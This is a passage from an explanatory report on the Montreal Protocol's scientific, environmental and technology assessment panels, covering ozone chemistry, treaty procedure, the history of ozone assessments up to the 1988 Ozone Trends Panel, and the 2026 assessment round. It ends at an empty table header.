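# The scientific, environmental and technology assessment panels of the Montreal Protocol

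## The ozone treaty and its three panels

The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer is a 1987 treaty that limits the production and consumption of chemicals that destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Its 198 parties, which are states and the European Union, set the limits, and three standing panels of experts advise them. The Scientific Assessment Panel (SAP) reports on the state of the atmosphere, the Environmental Effects Assessment Panel (EEAP) on the harm caused by ozone loss, and the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) on technologies that could replace the chemicals.

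### Why a long-lived gas calls for forecasts

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule. About 90% of it is in the stratosphere, which begins some 10 kilometres up, and there it shields the ground from harmful ultraviolet radiation. Salawitch, McBride and colleagues (2023) explain in *Twenty Questions and Answers About the Ozone Layer*, a companion to the SAP's 2022 report, that less ozone would mean more skin cancer, more cataracts and weaker immune systems, and would also harm crops and ecosystems.

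Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon. Manufacturers put them into spray cans, refrigerators, air conditioners, foams and cleaning fluids. Halons, which contain bromine, went into fire extinguishers. Industry liked these chemicals largely because they are so stable, and their stability is also the trouble. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down or washes them out, so over some years the winds mix them up into the stratosphere. Strong ultraviolet light there splits the molecules and frees chlorine and bromine atoms, which attack ozone. The simplest version of the reaction has two steps:

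Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second step releases the chlorine atom unchanged, so one atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules before it gets locked up in a less reactive compound. The damage is far worse over Antarctica, where clouds that form in the extreme cold of the polar stratosphere speed up the destruction and a ring of strong winds, the polar vortex, keeps the cold air in place. The result is the ozone hole, which scientists reported in 1985 and had not expected.

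CFC-12, once the standard refrigerant in car air conditioners, lasts about a century on average. If all emissions of such a gas stopped today, e^(−24/100), or roughly 79%, would remain after 24 years. The observed decline has been similar. On the timeline that NOAA publishes with the *Twenty Questions*, emissions of ozone-depleting substances (ODSs) peaked in 1987, while the total chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere peaked in 1998 and had fallen 18% by 2022. The close match is partly luck, since the actual mixture includes shorter-lived gases and emissions never dropped to zero. Scientists expect substantial recovery around the middle of this century if governments keep to the treaty.

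A government that waits to measure the damage before it acts will therefore face decades more of it. It needs a forecast of how much ozone there will be in 2050 under different production schedules, and someone who can judge how reliable that forecast is.

It is also hard to judge the treaty from a single year's measurements. The Antarctic ozone hole of 2026 was the seventh largest since satellite monitoring began in 1979, with an average area of about 25 million square kilometres between 7 September and 31 October. The Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that services the treaty, reported that scientists attributed the hole's size to weak atmospheric waves. These waves usually disturb the polar vortex, but in 2026 the vortex stayed strong, and the destruction lasted longer over a wider area. Ozone concentrations remained above those of the worst years of the early 2000s. Paul Newman,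 for many years the leader of NASA's ozone research team, added that in recent years the hole has tended to form later and break up earlier, which he takes as a sign of healing. A delegate from an environment ministry needs help to separate the effects of weather from those of chemistry.

### Who decides

The first ozone treaty, the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer of March 1985, commits its parties to cooperate on monitoring, research and data exchange. It does not require them to reduce their use of any substance, according to the short history in the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *48th Meeting of the Open-ended Working Group of the Parties* (2026). The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 introduced that requirement. It took effect in January 1989 and at first covered only some CFCs and halons.

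Developed countries had to act first. Developing countries received a grace period in which they could increase their use before their own limits began. These countries are called Article 5 parties, after the article that grants the delay. Since 1990, the Multilateral Fund has also paid the extra costs they incur in complying, and the parties refill it every three years. A country that asks for Article 5 status does not automatically get it. In July 2025, the State of Palestine, seeking support from the Fund, proposed that the parties recognise it as an Article 5 party. The question was still on the agenda for November 2026, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Issues for discussion* (2026).

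The parties take their decisions at the annual Meeting of the Parties (MOP). The Open-ended Working Group (OEWG) meets mid-year to discuss the panels' reports and prepare draft decisions. In 2026 the OEWG met in Bangkok for five days in July, with over 530 registered participants, and the MOP met in Kigali from 2 to 7 November.

A minor item from that year shows how a panel's finding can lead to a decision. TEAP's annual progress report had a chapter on technologies for destroying unwanted chemicals. Canada asked to put the subject on the July agenda, and the OEWG agreed to forward a draft decision on one of the technologies, the steam plasma arc. The Ozone Secretariat reported that the MOP approved it in November for concentrated sources of CFCs and of two later families of chemicals, HCFCs and HFCs.

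Other matters do not proceed past July. Lesotho proposed asking TEAP and the SAP for information on nitrous oxide, which it described as the last ODS outside the treaty's controls, then withdrew the proposal but may bring it back. The panels can draw attention to new developments in their yearly progress reports, but only the parties can formally request a study.

The parties to the Protocol work by consensus. In July 2026 a dispute over a committee's membership looked as if it might end in a vote, which the Earth Negotiations Bulletin noted would have been the first under the Protocol. The parties eventually agreed and approved the members by acclamation.

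### Adjustments and amendments

The parties can change the Protocol's controls in two ways, and a good part of the panels' influence depends on the difference between them.

An amendment adds chemicals or duties to the treaty. As with most treaty changes, it binds a government only after that government accepts it through its own national procedure. Under the 1997 amendment, for instance, a party that ratifies after the general start date is bound by the new rules 90 days after it deposits its papers (International Environmental Agreements Database, 1997).

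An adjustment tightens the limits on chemicals that the treaty already controls, and it needs no ratification. Article 2, paragraph 9 provides this power. In the copy of the Protocol at PacLII, a legal database, the paragraph begins "Based on the assessments made pursuant to Article 6". Article 6 calls for an expert assessment at least every four years. Paragraph 9 makes adjustment decisions "binding on all Parties" and brings them into force six months after the official notice goes out, unless the parties choose another date. The International Environmental Agreements Database quotes that clause in *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*. A new finding can therefore become a legal limit in every country that the control covers without a parliamentary vote.

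The parties first used this power in London on 29 June 1990. The Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) records that they cited the Article 6 assessments in the opening line of the decision, and that the new limits applied from 7 March 1991, about eight months later. According to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996), the adjustments adopted in Vienna on 7 December 1995 were to take effect on 5 August 1996, again after about eight months.

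Amendments take longer to take effect, and some parties may never ratify them. The parties agreed on the Beijing Amendment in 1999, but it entered into force only in 2002, according to UNEP's *Handbook for the International Treaties for the Protection of the Ozone Layer*. The most recent, the Kigali Amendment of October 2016, added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), substitutes that do not deplete the ozone layer but warm the climate. It took effect in January 2019, and in August 2026 the Ozone Secretariat counted 174 ratifications, with 24 parties yet to ratify.

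The parties usually bring a chemical under the treaty by amendment, which is slow, and then tighten its limits by adjustment, which is faster. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), an early generation of substitutes that do much less damage to ozone than CFCs, came under the treaty through the Copenhagen Amendment of 1992, and in 2007 the parties sped up their phase-out by adjustment. An adjustment can't limit a chemical that no amendment has yet covered, and it does nothing about HFCs in the 24 countries that have no HFC limits to adjust. The parties also don't have to act on an assessment, since under the treaty they "may decide" on an adjustment after one but aren't required to.

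### Three questions, three panels

The first Meeting of the Parties endorsed the panels in 1989. There were originally four, but the parties merged the technology and economics panels in 1990, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Assessment Panel Overview*. Each of the three remaining panels addresses a different question.

The SAP draws on hundreds of atmospheric scientists to assess the state of the ozone layer, the gases that destroy ozone, and the links between ozone and climate. In its 2022 report, the panel estimated that the Kigali Amendment will avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100, and found that emissions of HFCs, HCFCs and some CFCs still used as raw material for other chemicals were larger than expected (International Ozone Commission, *World Ozone Day 2026*, 2026).

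The EEAP assesses the effects of ozone loss on human health and the environment. Its members work mainly in photobiology and photochemistry, the studies of how light affects living things and chemical compounds.

What can be done, and at what cost? TEAP covers substitutes and alternative technologies, the production, consumption and emissions of the controlled chemicals, and the uses that the parties have exempted. Most of the detailed knowledge sits in its technical options committees (TOCs), each of which looks after one sector. In 2026 there were five, which the Ozone Secretariat lists in *Ensuring the viability of Montreal Protocol operations* (2026):

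- foams
- fire suppression
- medical and chemical uses, which include the propellants in asthma inhalers
- methyl bromide, a fumigant for soil and stored goods
- refrigeration, together with air conditioning and heat pumps

This list of committees may change. In November 2026 the MOP decided to restructure the medical and chemicals committee, and to have the foams and methyl bromide committees report only every two years unless the parties need something sooner. TEAP can also set up a task force, normally for no more than a year, to handle a single request that no committee can handle alone.

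Halon 1301, which airlines still rely on to put out fires in aircraft, illustrates how the panels divide their work. The SAP assesses how much bromine it adds to the stratosphere and for how long. The EEAP assesses how the extra ultraviolet radiation affects skin and crops. TEAP assesses whether aircraft could do without it, which requires knowledge of the industry that an atmospheric chemist would be unlikely to have. According to the Ozone Secretariat, a TEAP expert, Mr Chattaway, told the parties in July 2026 that the only serious alternative was a blend of a compound known as 2BTP with carbon dioxide, and that the aviation industry was unwilling to pay for its full development while future regulations might forbid it.

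Some problems belong to more than one panel. HFC-23, a very potent greenhouse gas, is a by-product of making HCFC-22, and atmospheric measurements imply that emissions of it are larger than the parties report. The parties asked the SAP and TEAP to look into this together because the work requires expertise in both the atmosphere and the factories. The panels' co-chairs also meet in the year after each full round of assessments to combine the main findings in a synthesis report.

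### What an assessment is

An assessment is a judgment by experts on the existing evidence, for people who have to make a decision. Researchers choose questions that look answerable and add new results, whereas a panel takes its questions from the parties to the treaty. The members read what others have measured and modelled, decide which findings hold up, and report by a fixed date even where the evidence is thin. They may do some calculations of their own, but their purpose is not to make new discoveries.

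It also differs from policy advice, and for TEAP the parties have written that difference down. TEAP "does not evaluate policy issues and does not recommend policy", according to the terms of reference in the Ozone Secretariat's *The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel Primer*, and it does not judge the merit of national plans or regulations either. It may say that a substitute exists, works and costs a certain amount. Whether to ban the older chemical is for the parties. (The SAP and the EEAP have no terms of reference of this kind.)

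In practice, technical advice is harder to separate from decisions than this suggests. The same terms let TEAP make technical recommendations when the parties ask for them, and some of the requests come very close to a decision. Every three years, for example, the parties ask TEAP to estimate how much money the Multilateral Fund will need. In May 2026 its task force put the figure for 2027–2029 at between $1.28 billion and $1.76 billion. This technical estimate rests on assumptions about what governments will do. One was that all 19 Article 5 parties still outside the Kigali Amendment would ratify it, which TEAP conceded was optimistic when Japan questioned it. The United States called the scenarios "maximalist", and several donors wanted estimates based on actual consumption instead of the maximum the treaty allows. China, Indonesia and others wanted the Fund to match the needs that TEAP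 had identified. The OEWG asked the task force for further analyses. In November the parties settled on $695 million, including $335 million in unspent money carried over from earlier. The total was a little over half the lowest figure in the May report.

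## From competing national reviews to the 1988 Ozone Trends Panel

For about ten years before the treaty, governments that worried about CFCs mostly asked their own scientists for advice. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, had proposed that CFCs would deplete the ozone layer. Nobody had yet measured such a loss, so governments had to rely on computer models, whose results changed every year or two.

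### Forecasts that rose and fell

The US National Academy of Sciences, a private society that advises the US government, released two reports on 13 September 1976. According to *The 1976 Reports of the National Academy of Sciences* (1977), one dealt mainly with the chemistry and the other with the environmental effects of releasing CFCs. The Academy estimated at the time that ozone would eventually fall by 7.5%. Three years later, a new panel under Harold Schiff of York University in Toronto estimated the loss at 16.5%, half of it within the next 30 years, as Jacobs (1980) reported in *New assessments of ozone depletion*. By 1984 the Academy had lowered its estimate to between 2% and 4%.

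These figures describe a steady state. The modellers assumed constant CFC emissions and ran the calculation until the gases broke down as fast as they were emitted and ozone stopped changing. Because the gases last about a century, the atmosphere would take a very long time to reach that state, so nobody could check the forecast against measurements soon.

A group at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California repeated the same calculation about once a year with the latest chemistry. *Model Predictions of Ozone Changes* (Johnston, Kaufman and colleagues, 1985) gives the results, and the table lists them beside the official estimates, including two from assessments involving the World Meteorological Organization (WMO). The comparison is rough because the Livermore group assumed emissions at the 1974 rate, while the 1985 assessors used the 1980 rate.

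| Year | Eventual ozone loss, Livermore model | Eventual ozone loss, official estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 14% | – |
| 1976 | – | 7.5% (Academy) |
| 1977 | 7% | – |
| 1979 | 19% | 16.5% (Academy) |
| 1981 | 5% | 5–9% (WMO) |
| 1984 | 4% | 2–4% (Academy) |
| 1985 | 7% | 5–9% (WMO/NASA) |

Most of the swings came from the laboratory, as chemists remeasured reaction rates or found reactions that they had overlooked. After 1977 the largest changes came from reactions that involve hydroxyl (OH), a short-lived fragment of the water molecule. Much of the chlorine in the stratosphere sits in hydrogen chloride, which does not attack ozone, and hydroxyl frees it:

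OH + HCl → H₂O + Cl

Hydroxyl also converts nitrogen dioxide, which destroys ozone in a separate cycle, into nitric acid, which does not. Raising the calculated amount of hydroxyl therefore increased the ozone loss predicted from CFCs and reduced the loss predicted from nitrogen oxides. In 1974 the Livermore group also calculated that a large fleet of high-flying aircraft, whose exhaust contains nitrogen oxides, would reduce ozone by 10%. In 1978 the group calculated that it would increase ozone by 4%. Johnston, Kaufman and colleagues asked for measurements of hydroxyl at altitudes between 20 and 30 kilometres because the forecasts depended heavily on it.

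### Each side with its own review

The British Department of the Environment also published a report in 1979, the year of the Academy's 16.5% estimate. According to Jacobs, the British authors thought that scientists understood ozone depletion too poorly for such estimates to mean much. A committee of the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) considered both reports when it met in Paris that November. Brasseur compared the official reviews that followed the Academy's first study and found that their authors sometimes disagreed sharply.

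The disagreement affected policy because American and European delegates could each cite official scientists in support of their position. The United States had banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978, and a 1977 law required its Environmental Protection Agency to rely on the Academy for scientific advice. The European Community, home to several large producers, preferred a ceiling on production capacity.

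In hindsight the British doubts look reasonable, because the Livermore figure dropped from 19% to 5% within two years. But the doubts applied in both directions, since chemists could also revise the forecast up again.

### The 1985 assessment

The review that replaced this contest grew out of a workshop at Feldafing in West Germany in June 1984. NASA coordinated the review, and Robert Watson, who managed NASA's research on the upper atmosphere, led it. *Introduction and Science Summary* (Watson and colleagues, 1985) lists the sponsors as NASA, two other US agencies, WMO, UNEP, the Commission of the European Communities and the West German research ministry. About 150 scientists from 11 countries contributed. They drafted the chapters at more than 30 small meetings between November 1984 and May 1985. In July, 32 people, including 19 chapter chairs and eight senior outside reviewers, spent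 a week at Les Diablerets in Switzerland criticising the drafts.

WMO and the three US agencies had already produced a large international assessment in 1982, with over 100 participants. The European Commission also sponsored the new one, so the main opponents in the coming negotiations had both helped to pay for it. An atmospheric modeller from DuPont, the largest CFC producer, ran some of the calculations.

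The organisers also changed how the modelling was done. Johnston, Kaufman and colleagues gave every modelling group the same scenarios and recommended reaction rates, rather than summarising published forecasts that rested on different assumptions. Any remaining differences in the results then came from the models themselves, for instance from how they represented the movement of air.

With emissions held at the 1980 rate, one-dimensional models, which treat the atmosphere as a single vertical column, gave an eventual ozone loss of 5–8%. Two-dimensional models, which add latitude, gave a global average of about 9%, with about 4% in the tropics and 14% near the poles. The results for growing emissions were probably more useful to negotiators. If CFC emissions grew by 1.5% a year or less, while carbon dioxide, methane and nitrous oxide kept rising, the loss would stay below 3% for the next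 70 years. If CFC emissions grew by 3% a year, the loss would reach 10% after 70 years and still be increasing rapidly.

The assessors acknowledged that these numbers deserved little confidence. In one test, modellers drew hundreds of sets of reaction rates at random from within the known measurement errors. For constant emissions, they calculated a loss of 5.7%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 percentage points, so a loss near zero was possible. Johnston, Kaufman and colleagues warned that a forecast of 7% in 1985 might well become 4% or 12% by 1988. Measurements from ground stations also showed no statistically significant global trend in total ozone between 1970 and 1983.

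The 1985 assessment ended the contest without settling the science. Edward Parson, a scholar of environmental policy, argues in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) that its authority mattered more, because it left governments without a credible rival to cite. The list of sponsors makes this plausible. Another possible reason is that the Livermore figure had stayed between 4% and 7% since 1981, so two separate national reviews written in 1985 might have reached fairly similar results anyway.

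### The reaction that the assessors left out

In May 1985, two months before the meeting at Les Diablerets, Joe Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported large springtime losses of ozone over Antarctica. They found seasonal reductions of 5–30% in 1980–84 compared with 1957–73. One of the two-dimensional models in the assessment gave a reduction of 2–3% there. Johnston, Kaufman and colleagues devoted a single paragraph to the article and wrote that it was premature to do more than "note it with great interest".

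Michael Oppenheimer, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues, in *Discerning Experts* (2019), a study of how environmental assessments work, find that the early ozone assessments missed the chemistry behind the hole. That is true of the forecasts, but the assessors had in fact come very close. Their chapter lists this reaction among several that might matter:

ClONO₂ + HCl → HNO₃ + Cl₂

Most stratospheric chlorine that is harmless to ozone is held in two compounds, chlorine nitrate (ClONO₂) and hydrogen chloride (HCl). As gases, they barely react with each other. On a solid or liquid surface, they react quickly and release molecular chlorine (Cl₂), which sunlight splits into single atoms. Stratospheric clouds over Antarctica provide that surface during the dark winter, and ozone destruction begins when the sun returns in spring.

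The assessors knew that the reaction ran quickly on the walls of laboratory vessels and thought it "quite conceivable" that it also ran on droplets of sulphuric acid in the stratosphere. They left it out of the models because nobody had measured its rate there. They also wrote that they could not quantify the uncertainty from unknown chemistry, so the error ranges covered only the reactions already in the models. All the groups had used the same recommended chemistry, so their results could agree closely even with the reaction missing.

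In an oral history interview (Brysse, 2009, *Neil Harris*), Neil Harris, who had been Rowland's doctoral student at the time, suggested some reasons for the neglect. Stratospheric surfaces are hard to reproduce in the laboratory, and chemists had plenty left to do on reactions between gases. Many of them also knew little about polar clouds, which were more familiar to people who had worked in Antarctica. A visiting researcher in Rowland's laboratory had tried to measure how chlorine nitrate reacts with water vapour but could not get a sensible answer, and he and Rowland assumed the experiment had been botched. It became clear only after the discovery of the ozone hole that the reaction had been taking place on a surface.

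An appendix to a 1982 National Academies report had also warned that researchers paid too much attention to the total amount of ozone and too little to changes at particular heights and latitudes. In 1984 Shigeru Chubachi of Japan presented low ozone readings from Syowa station in Antarctica at a symposium in Halkidiki, Greece. According to a WMO chronology, scientists recognised the significance of these readings only the following year.

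### What the negotiators knew in 1987

The governments that met in Montreal in September 1987 therefore had a forecast of ozone loss and an unexplained ozone hole. Albritton and Kuijpers (1999), in *Synthesis of the Reports of the Assessment Panels of the Montreal Protocol*, summarise the science as of 1985. Scientists could not yet distinguish any ozone loss caused by CFCs from natural variation. They expected substantial losses in later decades if emissions kept growing, and they expected recovery to take decades to centuries.

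Researchers had at least three explanations for the hole itself. One was chlorine chemistry on cloud particles. Another was a change in the winds, which might have brought ozone-poor air up from below. A third was nitrogen oxides formed during a period of high solar activity. In August and September, NASA sent instrumented aircraft into the hole from southern Chile. The measurements pointed to chlorine and bromine from human activities, but the scientists announced their first results only after the governments had signed the Protocol.

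The parties agreed to freeze CFC consumption and later halve it. The 1985 assessment had projected that the loss of total ozone would stay small for decades if emissions grew slowly, so its findings alone did not require halving consumption. That decision also reflected a view about how much risk to accept. *More Problems with the FJC Science Manual for Federal Judges*, a critique from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, attacks the familiar story in which scientists first reached consensus and governments then acted on it. The criticism seems right about the order of events, since governments signed while the most alarming observation was still in dispute.

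### Satellites against ground stations

By then another group was examining the measurements. In 1985, scientists had reported not only the ozone hole but also a worldwide decline in ozone, based on data from Nimbus-7, a NASA satellite that had measured ozone since October 1978. Its instruments seemed to show total ozone falling by about 1% a year, and ozone at an altitude of about 50 kilometres falling by about 3% a year. Ground stations showed a smaller global decline. If the satellite data were right, the loss already far exceeded anything in the forecasts.

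NASA set up the Ozone Trends Panel in October 1986 with two other US agencies and with WMO and UNEP. Watson chaired it, and more than 100 scientists took part. They reviewed the published literature and also reanalysed nearly all the ground and satellite data themselves, which most earlier assessors had not done.

The ground stations used Dobson spectrophotometers, which compare sunlight at ultraviolet wavelengths that ozone absorbs strongly with sunlight at wavelengths that it absorbs weakly. Many stations had kept poor records. But Walter Komhyr of the US agency NOAA had maintained a reference instrument since the early 1960s, and operators had compared their own instruments with it. Rumen Bojkov, another member of the group, corrected the station records using such comparisons and discarded bad data.

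Harris recalled that the NASA scientists came to the first meeting believing their satellite's measurements were probably right. Komhyr's account of his calibrations worried them enough to go back and check. At a later meeting (Harris was unsure of the exact order), Komhyr spent about an hour going through his method while the others tried and failed to find a flaw in it. By then Richard McPeters of NASA had found a fault in the satellite.

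The fault lay in a diffuser plate that darkened in orbit. The satellite measured ozone by comparing ultraviolet light scattered back from the atmosphere with direct sunlight, which the plate reflected into the instruments. As the plate darkened, it reflected less sunlight, so the atmosphere looked relatively brighter, as it would with less ozone to absorb the light. Earlier analysts had made wrong assumptions about the rate of darkening, and the panel concluded that nobody could determine that rate from the satellite data alone.

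The panel therefore rejected the large satellite trends. Only a few months earlier, *Global Trends in Total Ozone* (1988), a paper in *Science* based on the same satellite, had reported worldwide losses. When the panel adjusted the satellite record to match Dobson readings taken at nearly the same time and place, the decline in ozone between 53°S and 53°N was about 2–3% from 1978 to 1985. Part of that decline was natural, because the sun had moved from the active to the quiet part of its cycle, which should have lowered ozone by 0.7–2% by itself.

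The longer ground record contained a different problem. Earlier analysts had looked for a single trend across the whole year, and ozone varies more in winter, so their statistical method gave the winter months less weight. In a common version of this method, the weight of each month is the inverse of its variance:

b = Σ(bₘ/σₘ²) / Σ(1/σₘ²)

Here bₘ is the trend in month m and σₘ is its uncertainty. Suppose, for illustration, that ozone falls by 4% in each of four winter months and by 1% in each of the other eight, and that the winter trends are twice as uncertain. The plain average is a fall of 2%, but the weighted average is a fall of only 1.3%, so the method understates a loss concentrated in winter.

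Harris first compared ozone averages from the Swiss station at Arosa, where measurements started in 1926. For each calendar month, he subtracted the average before 1970 from the average after 1970, and found that the difference was most pronounced in the winter months. He found similar patterns at Bismarck in North Dakota and Edmonton in Canada, then fitted trends with margins of error. He thought that earlier analysts could probably have detected the signal if they had separated the seasons.

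### March 1988

The panel presented its findings on 15 March 1988, which NASA also used as the cut-off date for its assessment for Congress, *Present state of knowledge of the upper atmosphere 1988* (1988). After allowing for the solar cycle and a regular oscillation in tropical winds, the panel found that average annual ozone between 30 and 64 degrees north had fallen by 1.7–3.0% from 1969 to 1986. The fall for December to March was 2.3–6.2%. Models had predicted winter losses of 0.8–2.0% over nearly the same latitudes, underestimating the loss there as they had over Antarctica.

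The panel wrote that the changes in the Northern Hemisphere "may be due wholly, or in part," to rising trace gases, chiefly CFCs. It considered the Dobson data too weak to establish trends in the tropics or in the Southern Hemisphere outside Antarctica. It was more confident about the cause of the ozone hole, which it attributed primarily to man-made chlorine.

DuPont had promised in 1975 to stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed that they endangered health. When three US senators reminded the company of this in early 1988, its chairman, Richard Heckert, replied on 4 March that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts. On 24 March, nine days after the panel's announcement, DuPont said it would phase out CFC production.

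The timing makes it very likely that the panel had some influence. Mack McFarland, a DuPont scientist, had been a member, and Harris remembered him as unusually good at asking questions that moved an argument forward. The company therefore had an employee who had seen the evidence tested. It also had commercial reasons, because it was developing substitutes and the Protocol had just created a market for them. The panel's effect on the US government is less clear, because the Senate had approved the Protocol by 83 votes to none on 14 March, the day before the announcement. The parties to the Protocol agreed in London in 1990 to phase out CFCs.

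### Authority and error

Parson's argument and the finding in *Discerning Experts* are compatible, because an assessment can settle a dispute between governments and still be wrong about the atmosphere. In 1985 the assessors gave negotiators a common set of forecasts that left out the reactions behind the largest ozone loss on Earth. The competing national reviews had not predicted the ozone hole either, so the move to a single report can't fairly be blamed. The mistake did less harm than it might have, partly because governments chose to cut CFCs by more than the forecasts required and wrote regular reassessment into the treaty.

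Still, the omission is evidence against reading Parson to mean that a broad and authoritative assessment is also a reliable guide to the risk. Observers at a British station in Antarctica found the hole, and the Trends Panel found the winter ozone losses in the north only by going back to raw records. Harris's analysis of those records had not been published in a journal when the panel used it. He told Brysse that the stricter publication rules of later assessments would have excluded it.

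## Article 6 and the four-year assessment cycle

Article 6 of the 1987 Montreal Protocol requires the parties to assess the treaty's control measures (its limits on production and consumption) in 1990 and at least every four years after that. They must base each assessment on the available scientific, environmental, technical and economic information, and convene panels of experts at least a year beforehand to provide it. Although the treaty assigns the assessment to the parties, the panels' reports are usually called the assessments.

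Article 6 requires assessments at least every four years, and the early gaps were shorter. The Ozone Secretariat's *Assessment Panels* (2004) lists reports from 1989, 1991, 1994, 1998 and 2002, and the panels have reported every four years since 1994. In 2004 the Secretariat treated the 1989 reports as the first round, but in 2026 it started its count in 1991, which gives nine completed rounds and makes the 2026 round the tenth. The numbering below follows the 2026 count.

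### Four panels and one deadline

UNEP began setting up the panels in 1988, before the Protocol took effect, and the first Meeting of the Parties approved four of them in 1989. It also approved their terms of reference, the written instructions on what each panel must cover and how it should organise itself. These instructions, which the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex VI* reproduces, went as far as chapter titles and page limits:

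- The scientific panel had four chapters of 50–100 pages each: an introduction, polar ozone, global trends and model predictions.
- The environmental panel had seven much shorter chapters, on subjects such as human health, land plants, aquatic ecosystems and damage to materials.
- The economic panel had nine chapters, which included the benefits of using less CFC and the effect of financing and technology transfer on the cost of doing so.
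- The technical panel had an introduction and five chapters on groups of uses, namely refrigeration, foams, solvents, aerosols and sterilants, and halons.

The reports had to be ready ten months before the second Meeting of the Parties. That meeting adopted its adjustments on 29 June 1990, so the deadline fell around the end of August 1989, about four months after the parties approved the panels. UNEP's early start probably made it possible to meet this deadline.

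The parties told the technical panel to "explore all options to phasing out" the controlled substances. At that point the treaty required them only to halve their CFC consumption, and the London agreement to phase CFCs out was still to come. The parties kept the drafting of recommendations for themselves, and asked an Integration Working Group of the parties to combine the four reports and propose what to do about the control measures. The panels' co-chairs now combine the reports in the synthesis report, but proposing new limits is still up to governments.

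Shortly after the London meeting, the parties merged the technical and economic panels into TEAP. The two had overlapped from the start, since the economic panel's remit included the economics of technology. In 1989 the parties also wanted the economists to define and evaluate policy scenarios, but TEAP's current terms bar it from evaluating policy. The technical panel's chapters on refrigeration, foams and halons (now under "fire suppression") each still have a corresponding committee.

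The parties last revised TEAP's standing terms in 2012, while the SAP and the EEAP get only the instructions for each round.

### The 2026 round

The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXV/3*, which the parties adopted in Nairobi in October 2023, contains the instructions for the tenth round. By then the parties already had the 2022 reports, and the panels' co-chairs had met in London that April to work on the synthesis.

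The parties gave the SAP ten topics and TEAP eleven. The SAP's list still begins with the state of the ozone layer and the polar regions, as it did in 1989, but it now also includes supersonic aircraft, rockets, satellites, wildfires, volcanic eruptions and proposals to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. The last topic is any other issue relevant to the two ozone treaties, so the scientists can raise matters the parties did not list.

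Planning and drafting took up most of the next three years. The SAP's steering committee held a two-day planning meeting in York, England, in April 2025. The EEAP met for about a week each year, most recently in Bari, Italy, in 2025. In the year the reports are due, the EEAP and the TEAP's committees may meet twice instead of once. The SAP holds a single review meeting, and the Ozone Secretariat listed 66 participants for the 2026 meeting. At the review meeting, the co-chairs, steering committee, lead authors, review editors and invited reviewers go through the conclusions of each chapter and the summary for policymakers, and agree on the main messages.

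All three reports must reach the Secretariat by 31 December 2026. The co-chairs then write the synthesis. The parties set no specific date for it, but it must be ready "in time for the Meeting of the Parties". The Open-ended Working Group will discuss the reports in mid-2027, and the Meeting of the Parties will consider them late that year, in a joint session with the conference of the Vienna Convention. At that session the parties also expect to write the instructions for the next round, due in 2030.

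The parties will therefore wait about four years before they can act on the full answer to a question they asked in October 2023. That may be acceptable for questions about the ozone layer, which takes decades to recover, but it is a long wait for a question about which refrigerant a factory should use next.

### How the parties divided the question of PFAS

Per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances (PFAS) are a large group of fluorinated chemicals, many of which hardly break down in the environment. They are relevant to the ozone treaty because some HFCs and some of their newer substitutes turn into trifluoroacetic acid, a very persistent PFAS, in the air. Depending on the definition, some of the refrigerants themselves are also PFAS.

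In 2023 the parties asked the SAP to identify and quantify such breakdown products early and to find the main sources of emissions. They asked the EEAP to assess how these products accumulate in groundwater, surface water and elsewhere, and what effects they have. They asked TEAP to examine how new PFAS regulations could affect the treaty and the choice of alternatives in each sector.

A government considering a ban on a refrigerant because it forms trifluoroacetic acid would have questions that few experts could answer alone. It would need the SAP to estimate how much of the acid comes from that refrigerant, the EEAP to judge whether the amounts in water do any harm, and TEAP to say what could replace the refrigerant and whether the replacement would be flammable or use more electricity.

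The arrangement's weakness is that all three reports have the same deadline, so the EEAP has to judge the harm before it has the SAP's final figures, and TEAP can't wait for either panel. The parties tried to deal with this by telling the panels to exchange information as they write. They did not ask any single panel whether a substitute's benefits outweigh the persistence of what it leaves behind, so any joint expert view on that will probably be in the 2027 synthesis.

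The panels also published on the subject before the deadline. The Environmental Effects Assessment Panel told the parties in November 2025 that a paper on PFAS related to the Protocol would contribute to its 2026 assessment, and the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (2026) covered PFAS in the executive summary of its May progress report.

### News between assessments

Under decision IV/13 of 1992, the panels must tell the parties about significant developments without waiting for the next full assessment. The parties repeated the request in 2023 and left the panels to judge which developments "deserve such notice".

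The panels report most of this news in annual progress reports. TEAP submits its report to the OEWG in the middle of the year, and the SAP and the EEAP submit theirs to the MOP in the autumn. TEAP and the EEAP meet to write their reports, while the SAP's co-chairs consult each other and other scientists as needed, without a formal meeting.

The progress report is only part of TEAP's work each year. TEAP's 2026 report has four volumes. The first contains the sector updates under decision IV/13, and the other three respond to specific requests. Two of those cover funding for the Multilateral Fund, and the third covers HFC-23, a by-product whose measured emissions exceed what the parties report.

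The HFC-23 request shows how much faster the annual route can be. In November 2025 the parties asked for more analysis of the gap. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) scheduled its answer for September 2026, and that November the MOP heard an update from TEAP and the SAP and adopted a decision on it. The parties still could not explain the discrepancy. They asked the SAP for further analysis and encouraged governments to share their own measurements voluntarily, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

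### Whether to meet less often

The annual loop depends on annual meetings, and the trust fund that pays for them has been shrinking. This fund, which is separate from the Multilateral Fund, held $11.6 million at the end of 2021 and $4.7 million at the end of 2025. Part of the fall was deliberate. Spending dropped by about half during the pandemic, and the parties then approved contributions well below the budget (44% of it in 2022) to avoid building up cash. But many parties also don't pay what they agreed to. From 2015 to 2025, an average of 73% of the approved contributions arrived each year.

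In November 2025 the parties asked for options, and the Ozone Secretariat set out three scenarios in April 2026. The budgets below are sums of the Secretariat's yearly estimates.

| | Current pattern | Extended annual meetings | Biennial meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
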